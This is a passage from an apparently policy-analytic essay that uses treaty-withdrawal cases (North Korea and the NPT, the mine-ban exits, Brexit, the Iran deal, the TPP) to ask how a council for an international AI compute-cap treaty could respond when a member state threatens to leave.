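Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They give the example of a school board member who finds that orchestras make few mistakes even after their rehearsals have been cut by three-quarters. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply with most treaties because those treaties require little that they would not have done anyway.

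Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what states would otherwise do. In their model, two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general pattern is that deeper treaties need stronger penalties.

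They also find deliberate cheating where the management school would expect confusion. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit of 33,000. Both countries had the capacity to weigh their ships. Under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution, some states missed their targets even though the text was clear and they had enough time.

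Chayes and Chayes object that sanctions are costly, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect, so a theory that relies on them offers little practical help. Downs and colleagues respond that penalties need not come from a central authority. For example, between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to the GATT, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. They concede that the INF, CFE and START arms control treaties made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. But they suspect that these treaties required less change than they appear to, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

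Both sides cite the success of oil tanker rules as evidence for their view. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but many captains ignored the limits because nobody could see them do it. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the new rule being easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both probably mattered. By this logic, an AI treaty would do better to regulate chips and data centres, which inspectors can count, than to rely on developers' reports of their training runs.

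Downs and colleagues have the stronger case on exit. The best examples of dialogue also involved pressure. The United States tied progress on future arms agreements to the Krasnoyarsk radar. Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989 to avoid isolation, but the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions. A compute cap would also require deep cooperation, because developers have already trained many models above the limit set in two of the draft treaties.

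Persuasion also loses much of its force when a state can leave. As Chayes and Chayes note, withdrawal under an exit clause violates no obligation, although it may weaken the treaty. A government that can no longer justify its conduct can therefore give notice instead of complying or openly defying the treaty. The Soviet Union could have left the ABM Treaty over the radar, but it presumably stayed because it wanted that treaty and the ones the United States was offering next.

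The management school could still be right about most of a council's everyday work. A small member might fail to register a cluster of chips because it has no inspectors, or two parties might disagree over whether the cap covers further training of an old model. Talks and technical help suit both problems, but they are much less likely to stop an AI power that understands the cap and no longer wants it.

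### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT twice. It joined in December 1985 and should have accepted inspections within 18 months. It did so almost five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). It then declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, all from a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's analysis pointed to several operations, and American satellite images showed two disguised buildings of the type normally used to store nuclear waste. North Korea said they were military sites and kept the inspectors out.

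After the IAEA demanded a special inspection, North Korea gave three months' notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An article by Chayes and Chayes published that spring cited North Korea's acceptance of inspections as a result of international pressure.

North Korea blamed its withdrawal from the NPT on American military exercises with South Korea and the inspectors' alleged bias. The treaty's three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, expressed "regret and concern" and questioned these reasons in a statement to the Conference on Disarmament (1993). On 1 April the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaching its inspection agreement. On 11 May the Council adopted resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The Council called on North Korea to reconsider and to honour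 its obligations, and encouraged other states to help find a solution, but imposed no penalty.

These appeals did not persuade North Korea to reverse its decision. Direct talks with the United States began on 2 June, after 82 of the 92 days of notice had passed. Kenneth Quinones, who took notes for the American side, describes the last two days in *VOA Note #13* (2008). North Korea's negotiator, Kang Sok Ju, let the deadline approach in the hope of winning more concessions. His American counterpart, Robert Gallucci, held to his offer, although Washington feared that other states would follow North Korea out of the treaty. On 11 June, the day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, a North Korean delegate suggested that his country could "suspend" it.

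In a *Joint Statement* (1993), the United States and North Korea agreed on the principle of assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons, and on further talks. North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". In private, Kang added that North Korea's military would never accept a "special inspection", and Gallucci agreed not to use the term again. The United States kept North Korea in the treaty partly by no longer mentioning the demand that had prompted the North Korean notice of withdrawal.

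North Korea kept obstructing inspectors. In May 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that made it nearly impossible to work out how much plutonium it had produced earlier. In a document that the United Nations (1994) circulated, North Korea claimed a "unique status" under the NPT and described the suspension as provisional, on the premise that negotiations would continue. The United States proposed sanctions on 16 June, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war.

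Former president Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang and returned with an outline of a deal. President Bill Clinton soon announced that the United States would stop seeking sanctions while talks went on (Clinton, 1994, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). North Korea had promised not to refuel the reactor or extract plutonium from the spent fuel, and to let the inspectors stay.

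The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme, eventually dismantle it and remain in the NPT. In return, an American-led consortium would supply two modern reactors worth about $4 billion, with South Korea paying more than half. The United States would also arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, ease trade restrictions and give formal assurances against nuclear attack. North Korea did not have to open the two suspect sites until much of the reactor project was complete, a stage Fischer expected to take at least five to seven years to reach.

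The freeze stopped work on a larger reactor, due for completion in 1995, that could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. Critics complained that the United States was paying North Korea to stop doing what it should never have started, and that other states would copy it. Fischer concludes that the United States accepted uncertainty about the plutonium North Korea already had in order to stop it making more.

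### The exit of 2003

The deal broke down in late 2002. The United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the agency's inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that one day's notice was enough because it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993.

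The IAEA's Board referred the matter to the Security Council in February by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council passed the IAEA's report to a group of experts. China and Russia later blocked even a statement, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). The Council had taken no action when the full three months ended on 10 April.

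The parties never agreed on whether North Korea had left. The depositaries disagreed, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*, and so did the states that met to discuss the treaty that spring. The meeting's chair, László Molnár of Hungary, had found "diverging views" in his consultations, according to a statement that UNIDIR (2020) reproduces. He decided not to open a debate and took North Korea's nameplate into his custody. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports a general view that the exit took effect on 10 April, but the parties have issued no statement confirming this.

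Talks among six countries began in August 2003, and in September 2005 North Korea promised to return to the treaty, but it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, almost four years after the exit announcement, and extended them after another test in 2009 (International Peace Institute, 2010). North Korea has now carried out six tests, and its UN envoy has said that outside pressure will not change its nuclear status (South China Morning Post, *North Korea says nuclear status 'will not change' despite external pressure*).

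The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* warned that the exit could trigger further defections, but no other state has given notice of withdrawal.

### What persuaded North Korea in 1993

| | 1993 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| American offer | Direct talks and assurances against attack | Talks in a wider regional forum, but no non-aggression pact |
| Time to respond | Three months | One day, by North Korea's count |
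| Security Council | Resolution 825 | No statement |
| North Korea's arsenal | An unknown amount of undeclared plutonium | Perhaps one or two weapons, by an American estimate |

North Korea suspended its first withdrawal mainly because of bargaining, after the United States offered talks and assurances. It did not do so because somebody had corrected a mistake. It knew better than the IAEA how much plutonium it had made, and accurate evidence had helped to provoke the withdrawal notice. It also had little reputation to protect.

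But persuasion played a part too. The American promises of June 1993 conceded very little, and Quinones notes that the United States had promised every NPT member that it would not strike first with nuclear weapons. If North Korea feared an attack, even a small concession could have helped by changing what it believed about American intentions. The effect did not last without something more substantial, and the price rose to $4 billion within 16 months.

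In 2003 nobody made a comparable offer. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Losyukov, said that North Korea had been prepared to admit inspectors in exchange for security guarantees, and that the United States had refused those terms. He thought each side had misjudged the other, since he believed that North Korea had no nuclear weapons programme and that the United States was not going to attack. He was wrong about the programme. American officials would not reward North Korea for keeping promises it had already made. The invasion of Iraq that March gave North Korea another reason to want a deterrent.

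A better offer might not have worked, because North Korea may have intended to build weapons all along and used both sets of talks to gain time. Two attempts with one country are too little evidence to tell. The case does show that the Security Council's appeal achieved little by itself, and that a bargain delayed North Korea's withdrawal by nearly ten years.

### Five departures from the mine-ban treaty

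A state that wants to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines must give six months' notice and fully explain its reasons, but it does not have to show that its supreme interests are in danger. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. They also promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Finland announced similar plans in April.

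UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed grave concern in June, and the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on the governments to halt their withdrawals. Norway publicly regretted Finland's decision. None of the five states reversed its decision. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and all five had left by 20 February 2026.

The appeals came late, since the parliaments of Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia had already voted to leave the Mine Ban Treaty when Guterres spoke. They also relied on the fact that mines kill and injure civilians for years after a war. The five governments already knew this and had decided that the danger from Russia outweighed it. The UN could not reduce that danger, and it had no obvious bargain to offer because Russia had never joined the treaty.

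None of the three causes that Chayes and Chayes emphasise explains these exits. The ban was clear, the five states were able to comply with it, and they had done so for years. The idea of depth explains the exits better, provided we add that a treaty can become deeper after a state has joined. Giving up mines required little of the Baltic states when a Russian invasion seemed remote, but a great deal after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A compute cap could change in the same way. A government might accept the cap easily while it expects larger models to bring only better chatbots, then find it very hard to accept once it expects them to bring a military advantage.

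Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, so geography does not by itself explain the withdrawals. The treaty survived them, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and Lebanon in May 2026, bringing the membership to 162. The appeals may have helped keep other states in, but there is no good way to tell. The mine ban can withstand such losses because each member's restraint still protects people on its own territory. A compute cap would protect nobody for long if a leading AI power left and trained a dangerous system.

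### Four premises of persuasion in an AI treaty

To rely on persuasion when an AI power gives notice, a council would need some combination of four premises to be true:

1. The leaving state is mistaken about its own interest.
2. It will believe the council's evidence.
3. It still has time to change course.
4. It values its reputation more than a lead in AI.

These conditions do not all have to hold. A government that is leaving because of a mistake may stay once it sees the mistake, even if it cares little about its reputation. A government that has its facts right may stay because it would lose too much goodwill by leaving. In both cases, the government needs time to reverse its decision.

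Some mistaken beliefs would be easy to correct. If a government believes that a rival is training a forbidden model at a certain site, inspectors can check. It is much harder to show that a government is wrong to think it could control a superintelligence, because experts disagree. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese AI experts about the main risks would currently produce contradictory answers and no clear majority, but also thinks that dialogue could speed up agreement.

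A state may also understand the danger and still want to leave. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Explaining the risks to people in that position would not help much. They need a reason to believe that their rivals will slow down too, which a council could provide only if its inspections were good.

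A hidden cluster of chips is harder to check than a radar in Siberia, which is visible from space and whose distance from the border anyone can measure on a map. The leaving state will also distrust evidence that its main rival supplied. Governments tend to trust their own secret assurances more than those of other governments. During the 1980s, the United States reviewed its missile-defence tests against classified rules and concluded that they complied with the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes doubt that it would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

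The council would be more convincing if the leaving state's own experts could take part in the inspections and examine the raw data. Even then, true evidence can make matters worse if it exposes something the state wanted to hide, as it did in North Korea.

A notice period of four to twelve months may leave too little time for persuasion. In 1993 the talks that mattered began with ten days left, and in the Baltic states the parliaments had voted before anyone gave notice. An AI power would probably have ordered chips and promised its companies larger training runs by the time it notified the depositary, so changing its mind would mean admitting an expensive error in public. Persuasion has a better chance before the notice, so the treaty should let any party call for consultations as soon as another threatens to leave.

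Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's data centres. In that case, a great power would comply mainly because a violation would damage its reputation. That damage matters more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. A government that expects AI to supply most of what it now buys abroad would have less to fear from other countries' disapproval. Lawful withdrawal would probably also damage a state's reputation less than cheating.

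The council's arguments may make a government more likely to leave, because evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. Suppose that, on some scale, a government puts the benefit of a lead in AI at 50, the harm to its reputation from leaving at 20 and the added danger of a race at 20. It leaves, because 50 is more than 40. If the council convinces it that the danger is really 35, the harms total 55 and it stays. But if the same briefing also raises its estimate of the benefit to 70, it leaves after all.

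When a leading AI power is leaving, the weakest assumptions behind persuasion are that the state cares about its reputation and that there is enough time to change its mind. Persuasion is most likely to work on a state that is leaving over a specific fear that can be checked, particularly if it is not a leading AI power and depends on trade with the remaining members.

### What talks can achieve without changing a government's mind

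Consultation can be useful even if it does not usually reverse an exit, because it also produces information. A government that must explain why it is leaving commits itself to an account that inspectors can compare with its chip orders and power use. In 1993, the Americans learned from Kang's private remark exactly which demand his country's military would refuse. A council could learn in the same way whether an AI power objects to the cap, to inspections of military sites or to one particular member of the inspection team. The remaining parties could also use the answer to decide how worried to be.

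A threatened exit may also be a request for change, and a council that treats it only as an offence will not learn what the state wants. When Losyukov relayed North Korea's terms in 2003, nobody could be sure they were sincere, and nobody tested them.

A leaving state can also use talks to gain time. North Korea destroyed the evidence in its reactor fuel while other governments were still seeking an agreement. An AI power could negotiate for months while it finished a data centre. Inspectors should therefore stay at the important sites throughout, and talks should not extend any deadline unless the state freezes its preparations. Clinton obtained a similar freeze from North Korea in 1994 before he stopped seeking sanctions.

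The IAEA could investigate North Korea and report it, but it could not pay for two reactors or promise that the United States would not attack. An AI council would face the same limit. If a leaving state wanted access to advanced chips, a higher cap or a guarantee about a rival's military systems, the council could pass on the request, but only its members could grant it.

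## Negotiating with a party that leaves and with those that stay

The members of an AI treaty could give their council some of the bargaining power it lacks by agreeing in advance on what it may offer. The council would need that power for two negotiations, which would probably run at the same time. In the first, it would try to persuade the departing state to return or, failing that, to keep performing the core duties as a non-member. In the second, the remaining parties would repair the treaty, for example by splitting the cost of replacing the lost funding or deciding whether to change the compute cap now that a large developer is outside it.

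Each negotiation affects the other. If the council offers the departing state a higher cap, the remaining parties will want one too. If the remaining parties let the treaty collapse, the departing state will have no treaty to rejoin.

### The council's mandate

A negotiating mandate is the members' decision on what their negotiator should seek and how much it may concede. In the Brexit talks, the EU's governments set the mandate and a team led by the European Commission negotiated within it, as Walter (2020) explains in *EU‐27 Public Opinion on Brexit*. Article 50(4) gave the United Kingdom no say in the mandate.

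The EU adopted its negotiating directives almost eight weeks after the United Kingdom gave notice. If the notice period were four months, an AI council that took as long would use up nearly half of it. The members should therefore write a standing negotiating mandate when they conclude the treaty, and adjust it when a notice arrives.

The mandate has to include something the departing state wants. One option is chips, but a council owns none, so the governments that control the supply would have to commit a quota beforehand. The members could also offer shared benefits, such as computing time on jointly run systems for medical research. Or they could loosen the limits, perhaps by allowing larger training runs for narrow scientific models under inspection. This would cost the members no money, but it is the riskiest offer because it gives up some of the restraint the treaty exists to secure.

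The council or the conference needs the power to amend technical annexes without a new round of ratifications if it is to make such an offer binding quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedules for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds even those that voted against it. An AI treaty could put its compute thresholds in an annex with a similar rule, though a great power might insist on a veto over any change to the main cap.

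The last power is to extend the notice period by agreement. Article 50 gave the United Kingdom two years to negotiate, which the other governments could extend if they were unanimous and the United Kingdom consented. They did so three times in 2019, and the United Kingdom left ten months later than planned. In an AI treaty, an extension would keep the leaving state under the cap and its data centres open to inspectors. The other parties would also remain bound, so any member that felt threatened by a non-member's new data centre would need a way to object.

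Negotiators would have to decide how much of the mandate to publish. If every government knows the most the council will concede to keep a member, each has a reason to threaten to leave to get that much. But members may disown a deal that surprises them if the whole mandate is secret. The council could publish the kinds of concession it may make and the duties it will never waive, but keep confidential how large the concessions could be.

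### The accommodation dilemma

Generous terms reduce the damage from one exit but may encourage others. Walter (2021), in *The Accommodation Dilemma*, calls a response accommodating if the remaining members grant the exceptions a state demands or let it keep many benefits after it leaves. Accommodation preserves much of what both sides gain from cooperation, but it shows other members that they could improve their terms by threatening to leave. Refusing gives the remaining members their best result if the state backs down, but both sides lose if it leaves.

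Suppose a member demands a concession that would leave the others 8 units worse off. If they refuse, there is an even chance that it will leave, which would leave them 40 units worse off, so they lose 20 on average by refusing. If they agree, they lose 8, plus another 8 for each further member that demands the same. Agreeing is better than refusing if one other member copies the demand (a loss of 16), but worse if two do (24).

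The numbers are very different for a pivotal party. If the others would lose 200 from its exit, they lose 100 on average by refusing its demand. They would do better to agree even if four more members copied the demand, since their total loss would then be 40. This assumes that each concession brings the same loss, which may be true of money or computing time. It is not true of a higher cap, since several states training larger models could defeat the treaty altogether.

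Walter adds that the leaver's bargaining power affects what other states learn from its treatment. When a weak state wins concessions, many others conclude that they could win them too. A concession to a strong state is less encouraging because few others could demand the same. In an AI treaty, Norway might learn very little about its own prospects from a special arrangement for the United States, but China would expect the same treatment.

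Walter compares seven referendums in which voters rejected the terms of an international arrangement or chose to leave one. Greenland voted in 1982 to leave the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU. Its situation was so unusual that its exit was unlikely to prompt other members to leave, and it received a special status and a fisheries deal. Switzerland voted in 2014 for immigration quotas that conflicted with its free-movement treaty with the EU. The EU refused to renegotiate because other governments would have wanted exceptions too, and Switzerland eventually decided not to apply the quotas to EU citizens.

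The cases mostly fit the theory, but Walter classified the risks in each one knowing how it had ended. Iceland fits less well. After its voters rejected a debt agreement in 2010, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands offered better terms, although the theory predicted a refusal. When the voters rejected those too, the two governments went to court and lost.

### What the Brexit talks show

The United Kingdom wanted wide access to the EU's single market without accepting all its rules, particularly the free movement of people. The EU refused on the main points, even when the talks nearly failed. It compromised most over Northern Ireland, where a hard border might have revived an armed conflict. No other member has left since, and parties in other member states that had called for leaving largely stopped doing so.

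Opinion surveys suggest why this position was politically sustainable. Walter surveyed about 39,000 working-age people in the 27 remaining member states, in four waves from summer 2017 to December 2018. In each wave, 42 to 44 per cent wanted a hard or very hard line towards the United Kingdom, and a little over a third wanted a middle course. In the last wave, respondents ranked five goals for the talks. The table gives the percentage who put each goal first, including figures for those with a very positive or very negative view of the EU.

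| Most important goal | All | Very positive about the EU | Very negative about the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their country's trade with the UK | 34.9 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Stop other countries leaving | 24.2 | 39.3 | 4.5 |
| Make it easier to leave in future | 19.1 | 8.9 | 50.9 |
| Avoid a failure of the talks | 14.8 | 14.2 | 9.9 |
| Punish the UK | 7.0 | 11.0 | 4.7 |

Few people wanted punishment for its own sake. The EU's strongest supporters worried most about further exits, while about half of its strongest opponents hoped Brexit would make it easier for other countries to leave. People in regions whose economies depended more on trade with the United Kingdom were more willing to compromise.

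Walter tested for contagion directly in a larger set of surveys, with about 60,000 respondents up to December 2019. People who expected Brexit to go well for the United Kingdom were more likely to want their own country to leave, even after allowing for their general opinion of the EU, and those who expected it to go badly were less likely to. Support for leaving fell across the remaining members after the United Kingdom missed its first exit date in March 2019, by which time the EU had made clear that it would accept an exit without a deal.

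The evidence about governments is weaker. Walter compared the opening positions of all 27 and found that those with more national income at risk took a softer line. Governments with more reason to fear further exits took a slightly harder line, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Jurado, León and Walter (2018), in *European Preferences for Brexit*, distinguish zero-sum issues, such as the size of the United Kingdom's exit payment, where one side gains what the other loses, from cooperation issues, such as trade or counter-terrorism, where refusing to cooperate hurts both. In December 2017, they asked 1,500 people in Germany and 1,500 in Spain to judge possible deals with different terms. The published version, *Brexit Dilemmas* (Jurado, León and Walter, 2022), concludes that voters generally prefer a hard line on zero-sum issues but accept more accommodation on cooperation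 issues.

A council could use the same distinction between cooperation issues and zero-sum ones. It should be generous in sharing warnings about AI accidents or stolen models, even with a state that has left, because this is a cooperation issue. Chip quotas and budget contributions are closer to zero-sum, so concessions on them would cause more resentment among the members that stay.

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect than these comparisons. In December 2019, 11,543 people in the EU read about British requests for exceptions to single-market rules, and in an earlier survey 10,792 read about Swiss requests. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, randomly told some that refusal could damage trade, some that other members might demand exceptions too, some both and some neither. Walter combined the results with five similar experiments,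 on sanctions against Russia and on Turkey's veto over new NATO members. Reading about the harm refusal could do made people more willing to compromise, but the effect disappeared when they also read about the risk of encouraging others. The pattern was clear only among people who considered the other state uncooperative and the possible losses undesirable, who made up about three-quarters of the total.

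When a bigger danger appears, voters can become more willing to compromise with a state that has left. After the November 2024 US election, ECFR's *The cross-Channel reset* polled 9,699 people in the United Kingdom and the EU's five most populous countries. Majorities in Germany and Poland thought the EU should make economic concessions to the United Kingdom in return for closer security ties.

An AI council could not simply copy the EU's hard line. Walter cites an estimate that 2.6 per cent of the remaining members' economic output was at risk from a hard Brexit, a serious loss but one they could survive. If a hard line failed to stop an AI power from leaving, the remaining parties might face an uncontrolled race to build more dangerous systems. The leaving state would know that they had much more reason than the EU to make concessions.

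### How often threats to leave succeed

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, call withdrawal a last-ditch attempt to negotiate change. They found 488 exits from international organizations since 1914, of which about four-fifths were voluntary and the rest suspensions. There were 387 withdrawals up to 2022, or three to four a year. This is far fewer than Helfer's 1,546 because they counted only organizations with a secretariat and regular meetings, while Helfer counted treaties of every kind.

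By one estimate, states carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw. About half of the states that leave eventually rejoin. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Its third exit is due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

When a state drops a threat to leave, the threat has not necessarily worked, since the government may have been bluffing or speaking to its own voters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give no percentage for how often reform follows, and say that exit alone rarely leads to deep change. But they describe some successes, including the United States' 2018 announcement that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay each other. The United States won lower costs and cancelled its exit before the waiting period ended.

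Leaving also hurts the state that leaves. *Exit from International Organizations* links withdrawal to lower investor confidence and finds that other states become less likely to sign future treaties with the one that left. Withdrawal also reduces a state's chance of election to the UN Security Council, though this would not matter to the United States or China, which have permanent seats. The material losses are limited on average, but the book tested this only for economic organizations. An AI power that expected a large military or economic advantage would probably accept losses of this size.

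In the data, most exits involve one state with its own complaint, but the departure of a powerful state makes others more likely to follow. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that such states may share the same dissatisfaction rather than leave because another state did. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* adds that one exit seldom ends an organization and that the members often reform it, either to keep a state that is threatening to leave or after it has left.

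An organization can keep its members by making concessions and still fail at its task. In 1959 several whaling countries threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission because they wanted larger catches. The United Kingdom and Japan stayed after the commission loosened its limits, and the Netherlands left but returned in 1962. The commission kept most of its members, but the largest whales became steadily scarcer. A council that raised the compute cap whenever an AI power threatened to leave could likewise keep all its members without making anyone safer.

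Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise organizations to hold regular reviews in which every member can raise complaints, instead of answering each demand separately. They also find that states are more likely to leave when their power is declining, because they will have less bargaining power later. An AI council should therefore pay particular attention to a leading member whose advantage is shrinking and hear its complaints before it gives notice.

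### Iran's threat to leave the NPT

Iran is now using a threat of this kind. The United States and Israel began attacking it on 28 February 2026, and by November the fighting had paused without a settlement. On 20 September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) later quoted a senior member of parliament who called withdrawal a "serious national demand" and set out conditions for resuming diplomacy.

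By 23 November there were several bills to withdraw Iran from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had earlier said that Iran might leave if the attacks resumed. Both statements appear in RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Iran had not given formal notice, so the treaty's three-month notice period had not begun.

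Rezaei's version of the threat could help deter an attack, but only while Iran remains a party. Once Iran leaves, it can no longer trade its membership for anything. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate within Iran's ruling circles, so the delay may also reflect real disagreement.

Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, an Iranian lawmaker, said in September that senior officials had given instructions not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that even debating an exit in parliament could do further harm. He thinks Iran should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). An AI power could reason similarly and stay in a treaty until it had the chips and data centres it needed to race ahead, and by the time it gave notice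 of withdrawal, there would be little left to negotiate.

The NPT's other members have little to offer Iran collectively. Iran wants relief from sanctions, which depends mainly on the United States, and an end to the attacks, which depends mainly on the United States and on Israel, which never joined the treaty. An AI council could likewise have little to offer a member that threatened to leave because of a trade war or a military dispute.

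### Two rescues after the United States left

After the United States pulled out of two agreements, the remaining parties tried to save them. The first was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in February 2016. It could enter into force only if countries with at least 85 per cent of the group's combined economic output ratified it. The United States accounted for about 60 per cent, so the agreement could not take effect after President Donald Trump withdrew in January 2017.

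Japan and the other ten countries negotiated a replacement that kept most of the text. They suspended 22 provisions, half of them on intellectual property. The United States had pressed for many of these, including longer protection for certain medicines. The eleven can restore the suspended provisions by agreement, which makes an American return easier. They also changed the entry-into-force rule so that six ratifications would be enough, whatever the size of the countries. They signed the new agreement in March 2018, and it took effect that December.

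The second was the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The United States left in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. The EU forbade its companies to comply with the American sanctions, but many left Iran anyway because they valued their American business more.

In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, a company that would let European and Iranian firms trade without sending money directly between Europe and Iran. It completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. France also proposed a $15 billion credit line, but that needed American consent.

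Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the American exit, then exceeded them in stages from 2019. Talks on restoring the deal failed, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Walter cites the deal as an example of an institution that became hard to maintain even though the remaining members wanted to keep it.

| | Trans-Pacific Partnership | Iran nuclear deal |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit at stake | Access to the members' markets | Sanctions relief for Iran, nuclear limits for the others |
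| Could those who stayed provide it? | Yes, to each other | Only a small part of it |
| What the United States did next | Did not obstruct the others | Threatened companies that traded with Iran |
| Result | A new agreement within 14 months | Iran began to exceed the limits after a year |

The eleven trading partners still had something valuable to exchange, and the American exit let them drop some terms they disliked. Iran's remaining partners could promise trade, but the United States could stop their companies from delivering it. The trade agreement was also easier to change because it had never entered into force. Japan's skilful diplomacy helped, but equally skilful European diplomacy would probably not have saved the nuclear deal without American cooperation.

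An AI treaty without the United States or China would resemble the Iran deal more closely. The treaty gives each of them the other's restraint, which no third country can supply. A US withdrawal would probably be worse than a Chinese one, because the United States would take the leading chip designers with it and could use its export controls to put pressure on countries that stayed. If China left, the remaining members could still restrict its access to the most advanced chips and chip-making machines.

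The trade agreement is a better guide to the exit of a smaller party, and to the benefits of an AI treaty that members can provide for each other, such as joint testing, security advice and incident warnings. Negotiators should include enough of these benefits that some cooperation is worth keeping after a major exit. The remaining parties could then suspend or raise the cap while keeping the chip register and the inspections. In the earlier five-party example, B leaves when A does, but it might stay if the treaty let it train models as large as A's while inspectors remained in its data centres. The treaty would no longer prevent dangerous training, but B would be easier to bring back under a cap if A returned.

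### Terms for a departing AI power

Negotiators could write some duties for former members into the treaty, but a council would have to bargain for the rest after a state leaves. *The Disintegration Dilemma* argues that a state that has left a regional organization wants both to show its independence and to keep the cooperation it depends on. The balance varies with how politicised each issue was during the exit and how vulnerable the state would be without the other members. An AI power that leaves over foreign inspectors, for example, will find it hard to readmit them under the same name, but it may still accept a joint technical team or continue to exchange incident warnings.

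The terms below are in rough order of how well a council could verify them.

| Term | How the council could check it | Likely reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors keep their access to the largest data centres | The state admits them or turns them away | High |
| No training run above an agreed size | Chip and power records on site | High at inspected sites, low elsewhere |
| An up-to-date register of chips | Sales records, satellite images and visits | Good for very large sites, poor for small ones |
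| No transfer of chips or chip-making machines to other non-members | Export records and serial numbers | Moderate, because of smuggling |
| No release or transfer of the most capable models' weights | Monitoring of public releases | High for publication, low for secret copying |
| Prompt warnings of serious AI accidents | Comparison with accidents that others detect | Low |
| No research into more efficient training | Almost no outside evidence | Very low |

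The council should use its concessions to secure the terms near the top. A promise to stop research into better algorithms might be worth more than any of the others if the state kept it, but the council would have no way to know whether the state was keeping it.

The departing state's rewards should also be easy to stop. The council can't take chips back once a state has them, so a single large delivery would remove the state's reason to keep its side of the bargain. Computing time in another country's data centres would be a safer offer because the host can end it the day inspectors lose access. If the state insists on chips, the members could deliver them in small monthly batches, as the United States arranged regular fuel shipments for North Korea under the 1994 deal.

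Finally, the agreement should say how the state could return, since about half of the states that leave international organizations eventually rejoin. The council could reserve the state's seat for a few years and let it return without the other members having to ratify again. But it should return on the terms that the remaining members have at that time, because if a state could get better terms by leaving and returning, other members would have a reason to do the same.

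## Duties and penalties that continue after withdrawal

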